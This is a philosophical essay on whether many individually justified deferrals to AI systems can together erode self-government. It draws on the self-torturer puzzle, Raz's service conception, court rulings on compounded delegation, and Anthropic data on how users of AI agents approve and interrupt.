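In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Chrisoula Andreou describes the man's preferences as a loop. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Under the standard theory of rational choice, such cyclic preferences are irrational because nobody can rank the options from best to worst. But this man's preferences look ordinary. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and most would refuse a life of agony at any price.

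The person with a hundred kinds of decision can be in the same position as the self-torturer. The number of kinds she has handed over corresponds to his setting, the fifth of a right answer she gains each time to his payment, and her loss of self-government to the current. Suppose she can't tell a life in which she has handed over 30 kinds of decision from one in which she has handed over 31, and the same is true of every neighbouring pair. Each deferral then seems to bring a gain and no loss. The cumulative test doesn't stop her, because it has her consider what the next deferral adds to the loss, and as far as she can tell it adds nothing. She still has a reason to hand over one more kind, even though she knows exactly how many she has handed over, just as the self-torturer knows his setting.

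### A wrong step that nobody can find

There is a short argument that one of her steps must be wrong. Let *V*(*k*) be the value to her of a life with *k* deferrals. The difference between *V*(100) and *V*(0) is the sum of the changes in value from each of the hundred deferrals. If that sum is negative, at least one of the changes must be negative. Anyone who thinks that every step was an improvement and the result was a disaster must therefore deny that her options can be assigned values in this way.

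Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defended the standard theory in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) by questioning whether neighbouring settings feel the same. They give the self-torturer a trial period in which he visits the settings in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next one 96 per cent of the time, and call them "moderately painful" the rest of the time. Since he describes the lowest and highest settings differently, the percentages must differ between some neighbouring settings, and he should treat that difference as evidence of more pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, compare him to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. It misses most small increases, but at some point the reading jumps from 0 to 1.

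The person could run a similar trial by noting each evening whether she had run her own day. Suppose she says yes on 98 evenings in 100 when she has handed over nothing, and on 3 in 100 when she has handed over everything. The share of yes evenings falls by 95 percentage points over a hundred deferrals, so at least one deferral lowers it by 0.95 points or more. She has little hope of finding out which, because near the middle of the range she would need about 22,000 evenings, or sixty years, at each of two totals one deferral apart to clearly distinguish a difference of that size from chance. But if the share falls evenly, totals 20 deferrals apart differ by 19 points, and about 55 evenings at each would be enough.

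Voorhoeve and Binmore propose making comparisons of this wider kind. Their chooser, Alice, asks how much money would make staying at 0 as attractive as each setting. She might want $60,000 to give up a move to setting 11, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid a move to setting 749, so 11 is better for her than 749. This method gives every setting a single number, so the resulting rankings can't form a loop. The person could likewise compare handing over nothing with handing over 20, 40, 60, 80 or all 100 kinds of decision. With the *k*²/80 curve, she would value these totals at 15, 20, 15, 0 and −25 units. She could then stop at about 40 without having found anything wrong with handing over the forty-first kind.

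Making the steps noticeable doesn't remove the puzzle, since it still seems reasonable to accept a slight extra pain for a large payment. Voorhoeve and Binmore explain this by a common shortcut: people comparing two options ignore the ways the options are similar and decide on the rest. Alice finds the neighbouring pains similar and the sums of money different, so she takes the money without asking whether it is worth the pain. The psychologist Amos Tversky led experimental subjects into loops in this way, and when he told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* (2008) traces another supposedly reasonable loop to the same shortcut and recommends treating the preferences in it with suspicion.

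On this diagnosis, not all of the hundred deferrals were justified. If the person ignores the value of deciding a matter herself because that value is small, she hasn't made the comparison that the independence condition requires. Raz's theory can accept that at least one deferral failed the condition, but it also requires that people be able to know when an authority is legitimate. She may know that some deferral between the thirtieth and the fiftieth was a mistake without being able to know which. If the requirement is read strictly, the system would then have no authority over any of the decisions in that range, including those where deferring was good for her.

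Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think there is another kind of case in which no single step can be picked out as wrong. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker with stable preferences faces the same choice every time, so under the standard theory she should either smoke whenever she gets the chance or never smoke. Yet it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and quit. Deferral could carry a similar risk. If each deferral has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the person permanently unable to manage without the system, the chance is about 18 per cent after 20 deferrals and 63 per cent after 100. Someone might accept the 18 per cent risk but not the 63 per cent risk, even though the deferrals are all alike.

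Defenders of the standard theory can ask what has changed after twenty deferrals. If those deferrals have not harmed her, the next one offers the same gain for the same risk as the first. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a person can have aims that no single choice achieves or defeats.

### Right steps in a wrong pattern

Their main example of such an aim is writing a book. A writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to work. She could have read one more article and still finished the book, and the same is true of every other time she chose to write. But if she had read one more article every time she preferred to, she would never have finished it. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of acts can be irrational even if none of the acts in it is. To be rational, the writer must work often enough. At any particular moment she usually doesn't have to work, but she may, even when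 reading would be better considering that moment alone.

The self-torturer has two aims like this, making money and living relatively free of pain. He must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, but he need not stop in any particular week.

Self-government fits this description well. It requires making many decisions oneself, but hardly any single one is essential. Each of the hundred deferrals could therefore be permissible while all hundred together are wrong, which would make the four lines of the original puzzle consistent.

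The drawback is that the person is also free to refuse a deferral that would have improved the decision at hand, and it is hard to see what authority the system has over someone who is free to refuse it. Raz could reply that governing herself is one of the person's reasons, and that her reasons don't settle whether to follow the system on any one matter. But he called that kind of undetermined result uncomfortable, and here it would extend to nearly every matter in the series.

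Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets his earlier choices, blames his pain on an accidental injury and expects no further offers. He takes the money every time and ends up in the same agony, but he doesn't seem irrational. Someone who uses the one-at-a-time test reasons the same way, but can't be excused by ignorance of past and future offers.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's view also differs from the cumulative test because, for them, it matters whether more choices of the same kind lie ahead. They imagine Barry, whose back hurts as much as the self-torturer would at a setting where he ought to stop. A trustworthy researcher offers Barry $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he should surely take it. Similarly, a man whose illness has put 40 kinds of decision in the hands of carers would have no reason, on their view,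 to refuse a single chance to let an AI system choose his electricity tariff, whereas a person who has reached 40 in a long series of offers may stop there. The cumulative test gives both the same answer, because both have lost control of 40 kinds of decision. People who use AI systems can usually expect many more such choices.

*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that people's interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, and that it would be strange for a writer to aim at some vague level of sufficiency. If self-government is also graded, every deferral takes away a little of it, and the argument from addition applies again. This seems right about authorship, which Enoch thinks comes in degrees, but less right about abdication, understood as a state that a person is either in or not. Slater's account of public autonomy includes both degrees and a threshold. The two sides may therefore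 be describing different losses, one that grows slightly with each deferral and one that appears only when the deferrals are taken together.

### A stopping point and a reason to keep to it

Quinn thought that the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But if he planned to stop at setting 25, he will prefer 26 when he gets there and will still be able to choose it, so it is difficult to explain to him why he should stop.

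The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that the self-torturer should ask what will happen if he abandons his plan. If he goes past one stopping point for $10,000, he will have the same reason to go past the next, so he can expect to keep going to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person need not go that far, because he knows that the end is unacceptable. If he stops at 26, he is richer and feels no worse than he would have at 25, and they see nothing irrational in that. People often stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo without having chosen an exact minute to stop.

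Whether Bratman's argument works therefore depends partly on the person. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers the argument as one of three approaches to a predicament he regards as common. Andreou takes the middle position that reason favours earlier intentions only when a person needs to keep to them to avoid defeating her own ends. She would then have to keep to her plan unless she reliably stops in time.

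Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that moving up would always best satisfy the man's preferences, but denies that this settles what the man ought to do, since an act may also have to meet other conditions. Similarly, under the service conception, following the system may give the person the best chance of a right answer on every matter, but it still has to meet the independence condition.

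### The heap and the loop

Two problems are easy to confuse here. One is the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, which suggests that a single grain is still a heap. The same reasoning can be applied to deferral. If someone who makes all her own decisions governs herself, and handing over one more decision can never change that, then she still governs herself after handing over all of them. This conclusion is absurd, but nobody can point to the deferral at which she stops governing herself.

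The other problem is a loop in the chooser's preferences, which can arise without vagueness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou describes Jay, who can have a very stimulating job with low pay, a somewhat stimulating job with decent pay, or a dull job with very high pay. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each time the difference in pay is too small for him to give up the more stimulating work. But he prefers the third to the first, because the difference in pay between those two is large. There are only three options, and he sees all the differences clearly. A person's preferences could form the same kind of loop among keeping all her decisions, handing over those on money and health, and handing over everything.

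The heap problem can also occur without a loop. On the *k*²/80 curve, there is a best total number of deferrals, even though nobody can say which deferral is the one by which the person has given up self-government.

Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that their puzzle is just another version of the sorites paradox. They argue that the self-torturer has to decide each week whether a slight increase in pain is worth the money, as well as look for the point at which bearable pain becomes unbearable. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that this distinction doesn't apply to most vague projects, and that it doesn't hold even for the self-torturer. If he is right, the case for revising the standard theory fails. The vagueness of self-government would then be no more mysterious than the vagueness of baldness, and would give us no more reason to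 accept that a pattern can be wrong when every step in it is right.

Deferral to AI clearly raises the problem of the heap. It less clearly raises the problem of the loop, which requires the person to keep her cyclic preferences after looking at the whole series. She can list the decisions she used to make and ask whether she misses them, whereas the self-torturer can't inspect his current in this way. If she makes the wide comparisons that Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest, the loop may well disappear. It would then describe how people drift into deferring too much, rather than what they want on reflection. The heap remains, but it is a poor reason to continue, because she can stop before she defers too much without knowing exactly where that point is.

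### How deferral differs from the device

Unlike the self-torturer, who can never go back, a person can usually take a decision back from an AI system. If she could do so without losing anything, she could hand over all hundred kinds of decision, find that she disliked the result, and take back 60. But being able to reverse course helps only someone whose preferences don't form a loop. Andreou retells the standard argument about a man with $100 who owns a computer of type C. He prefers B to C, A to B and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each exchange he prefers. After three exchanges he has a type C computer again but only $97, and his preferences would lead him to repeat the exchanges. A person with cyclic preferences about deferral could likewise hand over every decision step by step, dislike the result, take them all back, and begin again.

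People with no loop in their preferences are also worse off when they go back than if they had stopped earlier, because their skills fade. Suppose, as before, that a person who is out of practice is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 70. If she hands over all 100 kinds of decision and then takes back 60, she can expect 72 right answers out of 100. If she had stopped after handing over 40, she could have expected 78. Practice may restore her skill, though not for decisions that come up once in a decade. The philosopher John Broome makes a similar point about Abraham, who could still have turned back at the foot of the mountain where he was to sacrifice Isaac. By then he had damaged his son's trust, so turning back was worse than never having set out.

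The self-torturer is better off in one respect than people deciding whether to defer to AI, because he can try every setting, including the last, each week before he decides. Nobody can learn from a short trial what it is like to have deferred on almost everything for ten years.

Some deferrals also take away more than others. A person may not notice any change after letting an AI choose her electricity tariff, but she will probably notice when she no longer decides how to spend time with her friends. Offers to take over her decisions need not come in an order that makes the loss gradual, and a large, obvious loss gives her a natural place to stop. The danger is greatest when she hands over significant decisions in small pieces. A system might begin by suggesting which friend to call, then draft the messages, and later arrange the visits.

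The most important difference from Quinn's puzzle is that deferring to AI may change what a person values. Quinn's puzzle depends on the self-torturer's hating where he ends up. A person who has handed over a hundred kinds of decision may be content, because she has come to care about convenience and no longer sees the point of deciding for herself. Bratman's argument then gives her no reason to keep to her plan, since she won't regret abandoning it. Anyone who judges her choices only by her preferences must decide whether to use her earlier or her later ones, and judged by the later ones, everything she did was right.

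Raz is in a stronger position, because he thinks reasons don't depend on what people believe about them. If running her own life was worthwhile, it may still be worthwhile after she stops caring about it, and he can say she has lost something. But she may also be content because she has learned what matters to her. Her earlier and later selves may both be biased, and asking the system which is right would be another deferral.

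### Caps, reserved decisions and review dates

Someone who wants to avoid drifting could cap the number of decisions she hands over, keep certain decisions for herself, or set dates to review the whole arrangement. Following any of these policies will at some point mean doing something that looks worse than the alternative.

Suppose she caps the kinds of decision she hands over to the system at 40, and it then offers to take over her car insurance, which she handles badly. Accepting would improve her choice of policy and barely affect how much of her life she runs. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, she does nothing wrong if she accepts and stops at 41, because the cap is only one of many acceptable places to stop.

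She has reason to refuse one more deferral because she might not stop there. On the *k*²/80 curve, going from 40 deferrals to 100 would leave her 45 units worse off, while one more deferral would gain her at most one unit. So a chance of more than 1 in 45 that this exception leads to all the others is enough reason to refuse. Few people could honestly put the risk lower than that, especially if they have already broken such a rule once.

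The service conception allows this justification. Like a drug regulator, a cap can be wrong in a single case and still bind a person, if she would follow her reasons better by keeping to it than by judging each offer separately. The cap then excludes the reason that tempts her to exceed it, which is that the system would choose better insurance. It works like the speed limiter that Raz thought compatible with self-reliance. But the cap has no authority over someone who reliably stops in time without it. Like the pharmacologist, she does better by trusting her own judgement.

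A more ambitious defence would bind her too. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a person should follow whichever way of deliberating serves her best, even when it calls for an act that doesn't serve her best. They apply this to a case in which a billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who intends at midnight to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives before the toxin is due to be drunk, but they think that someone who did well to form the intention should still drink it. Many people find that absurd, so a cap is easier to defend if it depends instead on a more ordinary reason, the risk of sliding.

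A cap also requires a way to count kinds of decisions. Letting the system manage "the household" could count as handing over one kind of decision or fifteen, and she can always stay within her limit by describing the decisions more broadly.

She could instead reserve decisions about where to live, what work to do, whom to spend time with and how to vote, and let the system handle the rest. This is easier to monitor than a numerical rule, and it protects the decisions most closely connected with each other, where authorship seems to matter most.

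Breaking this policy once may bring a much larger gain than breaking a cap. If the system is more likely than a buyer to recognise a bad house, following its advice could save her years of trouble. She doesn't stop running her life by leaving one such choice to it, any more than a writer gives up her book by taking a day off. She may keep the decision, but having reserved it in advance doesn't make it wrong to hand it over. When enough is at stake, it may even be wrong to keep it. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that nobody may go on typing while someone they love is in a burning building. Similarly, a person whose life depends on a diagnosis shouldn't insist on making it herself.

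If a decision fails the independence condition, the service conception can directly justify reserving it, and breaking the policy wouldn't be an improvement overall. The harder case is a decision that passes the condition on its own and that she keeps only because of the others. Robert Nozick suggested that people can let one act stand for many, so that a man trying to control his weight sees one extra helping as overeating in general. She might likewise see letting the system choose her house as giving up her life to it. If the choice really does express something important to her, this adds to the value of making it herself, and the condition already takes account of that. If she has merely trained herself to feel this way, the feeling is another useful device, and its authority depends on how often it prevents a worse mistake.

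An annual review takes only time. It doesn't forbid any deferral, so keeping to it never requires her to accept a worse decision about insurance or a house. A fixed date helps because postponing the review by a week will seem harmless on any given day, and a person who always postpones it will never do it.

The service conception allows reviews and comes close to requiring them, because a serious review of all her deferrals could examine them as a whole, which a hundred short inquiries do not.

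At the review, she should compare her life with the one she had before she began handing over decisions. If she hands over five kinds of decision a year and always compares her position with last year's, she repeats the self-torturer's mistake in slightly larger steps. On the figures in the evening diary, the difference is less than 5 percentage points over one year but almost 24 over five. Since her values may have changed, it would also help to have written down at the start what she wanted to keep and why. She could still reject her earlier view, but she would have to do so knowingly.

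A review can't stop her from continuing, so someone who doesn't trust herself may want a firmer commitment. She can arrange for a penalty, as people do when they put savings into a fund that charges for early withdrawal. Making an exception would then leave her no better off, so she needs no special theory of rationality to refuse it. She could also promise a friend not to go past a certain point without talking to him. Unlike a promise to be a slave, this promise would give her more control over her life, which is what Raz valued in promises. The friend can release her from it if her car insurance really is hopeless.

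## How courts have judged delegations in combination

Courts sometimes have to decide whether two transfers of power that would each be lawful alone are unlawful together. Courts in three cases, two American and one German, reached different answers and gave reasons that could be applied to deferral. The cases are only analogies, because none concerned AI and judges interpret a particular constitution rather than ask whether a delegation helps people act on their reasons. A delegation can therefore be lawful and still be a mistake. But the judges had to explain what makes transfers of power add up, whereas the curve in the earlier examples was based on the assumption that they do.

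### Two layers of protection

The US Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that Congress created in 2002 to regulate the auditors of public companies. The Board could write rules for accounting firms, inspect them and fine them up to $15 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, appointed the Board's five members but could dismiss them only for serious failings, such as wilfully breaking the securities laws, and only after a formal hearing. The President, in turn, could dismiss the commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

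The Court had already accepted each kind of protection separately. In 1935 it let Congress protect the heads of an independent commission from dismissal by the President, and in 1886 and 1988 it let Congress protect certain lower officials from dismissal by their superiors. Nobody in the 2010 case asked it to reconsider those decisions. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress could not put one protection on top of the other for officials with this much power.

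Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the two-layer arrangement "does not merely add to the Board's independence, but transforms it". He reasoned that if the Commission could dismiss Board members at will, it would be responsible for everything the Board did, and the President could hold the commissioners to account for it. Because Board members have their own protection, the commissioners are responsible only for judging whether there are grounds for dismissal. A President who thinks a Board member is neglecting his duties can't dismiss that member. The President also can't dismiss commissioners who disagree, unless their judgement is so unreasonable that it amounts to misconduct.

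The cumulative test requires this structure, in which each layer reduces the President's control and the two together reduce it by more than the sum of their separate effects. A judge assessing each layer separately would have approved both.

The Supreme Court also rejected the argument that the Board needed independence because its work required expertise. Roberts wrote that people can have "a government that benefits from expertise without being ruled by experts". He also worried that Congress could keep adding layers. If it could use two, he saw no reason why it couldn't use three, and the government's lawyer had been unwilling to concede at the hearing that even five would be too many.

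The Court chose a modest remedy, striking out the Board members' protection from removal and letting the Board continue. Roberts acknowledged that several provisions had worked together to produce the violation, and that Congress could have cured it in other ways, such as by turning the Board into an advisory panel. The Court left the choice among those wider changes to Congress. Similarly, a person who has deferred too much can choose which deferrals to take back.

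### What later rulings have left of it

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He claimed none of the grounds the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld his power to do this by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. It cited the 2010 case as one of the steps toward that result.

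This ruling leaves the accounting board's members no safer from dismissal, but it weakens the 2010 case as evidence that acceptable parts can make an unacceptable whole. If even one layer of protection is unlawful for commissioners with executive power, the 2010 combination probably contained an unlawful part all along. Someone who thinks that justified deferrals always make a justified total could say that she would expect a bad total to include at least one bad step.

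Roberts's explanation of how the layers interact holds despite this objection, because a second layer can make the loss of control disproportionately worse whether or not the first was lawful.

The question could also come up again. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether Congress may protect lower officials from removal, the inner layer of protection in the 2010 case. According to the report, another ruling from the same day upheld the protection of the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let one governor argue her case. If the governors keep their protection, a protected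 official serving under them would raise the same problem as in 2010.

### Two delegations that did not compound

Americans pay a small charge on their phone bills so that poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries can have phone and internet service. Congress set up the scheme in 1996 and left it to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to decide how much money to raise. Every quarter the FCC divides the scheme's projected costs by the phone companies' projected revenues, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its revenue. A private non-profit company, known as the Administrator, prepares the projections.

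A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in 2024 without deciding that either Congress's delegation to the FCC or the FCC's delegation to the Administrator was unlawful by itself. It relied on the 2010 case for the principle that "two constitutional parts do not necessarily add up to a constitutional whole", which closely resembles the puzzle about deferrals.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Kagan first approved each delegation separately. Congress had told the FCC which people to help, limited it to services that are essential, affordable and widely used, and let it raise only as much as those services cost. The Administrator only gave advice. The FCC appointed the Administrator's directors and approved its budget, and the Administrator had to ask the FCC whenever a rule was unclear.

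The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the projections. Kagan replied that it doesn't matter how often an agency changes the advice, as long as the advice needs the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", to take effect. She added that a low rate of changes is hard to interpret, because the two bodies might settle their differences informally beforehand or the task might leave little to disagree about.

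Kagan then explained why the two delegations did not compound. In the 2010 case, both layers limited the President's power to dismiss officials, so they operated "on a single axis" and each made the other's effect worse. In the 2025 case, by contrast, one rule stops Congress from letting an agency make law, and the other stops the government from letting private bodies govern. If the FCC made no law and the Administrator did no governing, she saw nothing that could combine into a violation.

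That conclusion follows if a lawful delegation takes no control from the public, because two such delegations would then take none together. But Justice Kavanaugh, who joined Kagan's opinion, wrote a concurrence quoting Justice Scalia's remark that the debate over delegation is over "a question of degree". If so, a lawful delegation may still take away some of what the rule protects. Whether two delegations lie on the same axis also depends on how they are described. Kagan accepted that these two would share an axis if it were defined "impossibly broadly". The appeals court had democratic accountability in mind, which is broad, but the 2010 judgment had itself described a chain of accountability running from officials through the President to the public.

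Kavanaugh also seems to have thought that different kinds of delegation can make each other worse. He accepted that Congress could give broad powers to officials the President can dismiss, but thought that giving the same powers to officials the President can't dismiss would raise a serious constitutional problem. He suggested that courts might apply a stricter rule to such delegations, so that how broad a power could be would depend partly on whether its holder can be dismissed. The problem didn't arise in 2025 because no statute protects the FCC's members from dismissal.

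The judgment is a weak precedent against combination arguments in general. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the challengers presented their two complaints to the Supreme Court as separate grounds. Kagan addressed the combination in about two pages, and only because the appeals court had relied on it.

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He objected mainly to the first delegation, because he thought the charge was a tax and that Congress must normally set a tax's rate. He pointed out that the rate had risen from less than 4 per cent of the companies' relevant revenue in 1998 to almost 37 per cent in 2025, though he accepted that part of the rise came from a fall in that revenue. He argued that even a ridiculously high cap of $5 trillion would have some value, because every member of Congress would have to defend it to voters.

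His complaint about the Supreme Court's record is more relevant to deferral. He thought the Court was vigilant when one branch of government seized another's power, but weak when Congress willingly gave up its own. Each time the Court lets such a surrender stand, he wrote, it moves Americans "one step closer to being subjects of quadrennial kings and long-tenured bureaucrats". He was describing a gradual surrender of power, but he would have stopped it by judging each step more strictly rather than by judging their combined effect.

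### A limit on the total

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a much longer series of delegations. By 2009, Germany had been transferring powers to European institutions for more than half a century, one treaty at a time. The Lisbon Treaty would transfer more, and its opponents argued that it would leave the German parliament with too little to decide.

In its Lisbon judgment of June 2009, the court let Germany ratify the treaty but set limits for the future. It reasoned from the right to vote, which is worth little if the parliament that people elect has nothing important left to decide. Powers may pass to the European Union one by one, but the member states must keep enough room to shape the economic, cultural and social conditions in which their citizens live. The court named five areas as especially sensitive:

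- criminal law;
- the use of force by the police and the army;
- basic decisions about taxes and public spending;
- social policy;
- matters of particular cultural importance, such as family law, schools and religion.

The court said this did not require the state to keep a fixed number of powers or any particular kinds of power. The list therefore shows where transfers deserve the most caution, but it doesn't forbid every transfer in those areas.

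The second limit is that Germany may give the Union powers, but not the power to decide for itself which powers it has, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The Lisbon Treaty came close to giving the Union this power in a clause that let the Union's governments replace unanimous voting with majority voting in many areas without a new treaty, unless a national parliament objected within six months. The court held that it was not enough for the German parliament not to object, and that Germany's representative could agree to such a change only if the parliament had first passed a law approving it.

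Critics, including the legal scholars Daniel Halberstam and Christoph Möllers in the *German Law Journal* in 2009, have called the list arbitrary. The court said that people had always regarded these areas as sensitive, but it didn't justify that view. Monetary policy isn't on the list, although it affects living conditions as much as most of the areas that are. Germany had already given up its own currency, so the court may have just listed the powers the state still had. Later in 2009, the Czech Constitutional Court declined a request to list the powers that the Czech state could never transfer, and left the question mainly to the legislature.

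A list can be useful even if a different one would also have been reasonable, such as a person's list of the decisions she reserves for herself. But she can revise her list whenever she likes, whereas the German court derived its limits from a part of the constitution that parliament can't amend.

### The same line of control

The two American cases suggest asking whether several delegations weaken the same line of control. Suppose the town council's AI system makes ten mistakes in the budget. The town's officers check the draft and catch 80 per cent of them, and then a committee of councillors independently catches 80 per cent of the rest. On average, 0.4 mistakes get through. If the council replaces the officers' check with a second AI system that misses every mistake the first one makes, two get through. The same happens if it replaces only the committee's check. If it replaces both, all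 ten get through. Each replacement alone adds 1.6 mistakes, but the two together add 9.6, three times the sum of their separate effects.

Now suppose the system makes ten mistakes about roads and ten about libraries, and a different officer checks each subject and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. Removing either check lets through eight more mistakes, and removing both lets through 16 more. These delegations don't compound, so the council can safely judge them one at a time.

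The subjects are rarely this separate. If the same officers check roads and libraries, and they lose skill as the council delegates more, then delegating one subject also weakens control over the other. A shared supplier could have the same effect. The council therefore has to look at who does the checking, because a list of subjects won't show that.

The council could easily meet Kagan's standard for advice. Under it, the council is in control as long as none of the system's answers takes effect without a vote, even if it approves every one. But Kagan was describing an adviser that applied detailed rules and had no power to make policy. Her explanation that there might be little to disagree about fits a system that calculates housing benefit under the council's rules much better than one that decides who ought to get it.

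The council could go further and let the system's answers take effect unless a councillor objected within 14 days. The Supreme Court accepted a similar provision in the FCC's rules because the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the charge before the 14 days began. The German court also refused to treat silence as consent. Neither judgment supports an arrangement in which the council decides only by staying silent.

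Metzger (2003), in *Privatization as Delegation*, warned that American law could discourage governments from supervising their private contractors. Courts usually applied constitutional limits to a contractor only if the government was closely involved in the particular act being challenged, so a government could escape scrutiny by supervising less. She proposed that courts ask whether the delegation itself includes adequate means of holding the contractor to those limits. For the council, this means deciding, before it hands anything over, who will check the system and what residents can do about a mistake.

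### What remains

The German judgment suggests looking at what the council still decides. A council that handed over only the budget would keep 99 of its 100 kinds of decision, but it might give up most of its power to shape the town, since the budget limits nearly everything else it does. Another council might hand over 80 kinds, including road repairs, parking and library hours, and keep the budget, housing, schools and planning. It would have a better claim to govern itself, although it had deferred far more often.

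This is a problem for any version of the cumulative test that counts every deferral equally. Under the *k*²/80 curve, the budget counts the same as library hours, so the first council's single deferral would pass and the second council's 80 would fail. A better curve would give the budget more weight, but someone would have to choose the weights, and critics could raise the same objection to that choice as they did to the German list.

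Neither Cordelli nor the German court asked whether the recipient of the power makes better decisions. Raz does ask this, but a defender of his view could still use the court's list to identify the decisions for which governing oneself matters most.

### The power to take back

The council could fail the German court's second limit without handing over any important decision. Suppose it receives a thousand questions a year and lets the system sort them, with the system settling the routine ones and sending the rest to councillors. At first the system sends them 300. As its record improves, it classes more questions as routine, and five years later it sends 50. The council never voted to hand over the other 250, but by letting the system do the sorting, it let the system determine the extent of its own authority.

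A council vote on the categories would fix this, provided the council could also reverse them. The 2010 judgment suggests two conditions for that. The first is that one council shouldn't bind the next. Roberts wrote that a President may restrain himself in dealing with subordinates but may not bind his successors by reducing their powers. A council that signed a 20-year contract with no way out would give away choices that belong to councils the residents haven't yet elected.

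The second condition is that the power to take decisions back must be precise enough to use. The government had argued that the Commission controlled the accounting board through the board's budget and powers. The Supreme Court answered that the Commission could not properly supervise individual members if it had to "destroy the Board in order to fix it". Similarly, a council that can only cancel its whole contract won't give up a hundred services to correct one, so it has little control over how the system handles school places.

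A legal right to withdraw may also be hard to use. The Lisbon Treaty expressly allows states to leave the Union, which the German court took as a sign that they remain sovereign. The United Kingdom took more than three and a half years to leave after its vote, even with a working government and civil service. A town whose officers had forgotten how to do their jobs would have the same legal right, but would need to train new officers before using it.

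The German court would forbid the council to let the system choose which matters to defer on, however well it chose. Raz's service conception, applied matter by matter, would favour letting the system choose if it did so better than the councillors. A defender of Raz could avoid this conclusion only by giving special weight to the choice of what to defer on, as in the case of the person who let a system tell her how many decisions to keep.

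## What people and firms now hand to AI, and what control they keep

The arguments about the hundred deferrals and the town council assume that people who defer to AI go on to defer more, and that they can lose control over the total as a result. Most of the evidence on both premises comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic can see how customers use its products, which outside researchers mostly can't, but it also earns more when customers use them more.

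### Whether deferrals accumulate

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that Anthropic classed 43 per cent of Claude use in early 2025 as automation, where the AI performs a task directly. Anthropic classed the other 57 per cent as augmentation, where a person and the AI work on a task together.

When Anthropic compared countries, allowing for differences in the tasks people brought, it found that users in high-adoption countries were less likely to delegate complete tasks to Claude and more likely to learn from it or work back and forth with it. This counts against the idea that using AI more leads directly to deferring to it more. But countries differ in many ways, and the comparison can't show how one person changes as she uses AI more.

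Programmers use Claude Code, an AI agent, to write and run code. An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. When Anthropic studied Claude Code, its standard settings made users approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose gradually to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

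The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, so the rise probably reflects both what people learn with experience and which people keep using the product.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of independent work by Claude Code also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. These times did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only reason people handed over more. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which is consistent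 with a series of justified deferrals.

Agent use was concentrated in software engineering, which made up almost half the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its business customers. No other field made up more than a few per cent. Programmers who let an agent edit their files unsupervised may still make other decisions themselves, such as which pension fund to choose.

### Approving less and interrupting more

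More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

It makes sense that experienced users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often. A user who approves every action herself can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she approves actions automatically, interrupting is her main way to stop a bad one. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from giving permission in advance to watching the work and stepping in. If they had stopped supervising, interruptions would not have risen.

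The figures don't show that experienced users watch more closely, however. Suppose people interrupted only in sessions with automatic approval, and in a quarter of the turns there. If the share of such sessions rose from 20 to 40 per cent, interruptions would rise from 5 to 10 per cent of all turns without anyone becoming more vigilant. Anthropic's findings are close to this. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

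People interrupt AI for reasons other than to correct it. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, users had enough help to continue on their own.

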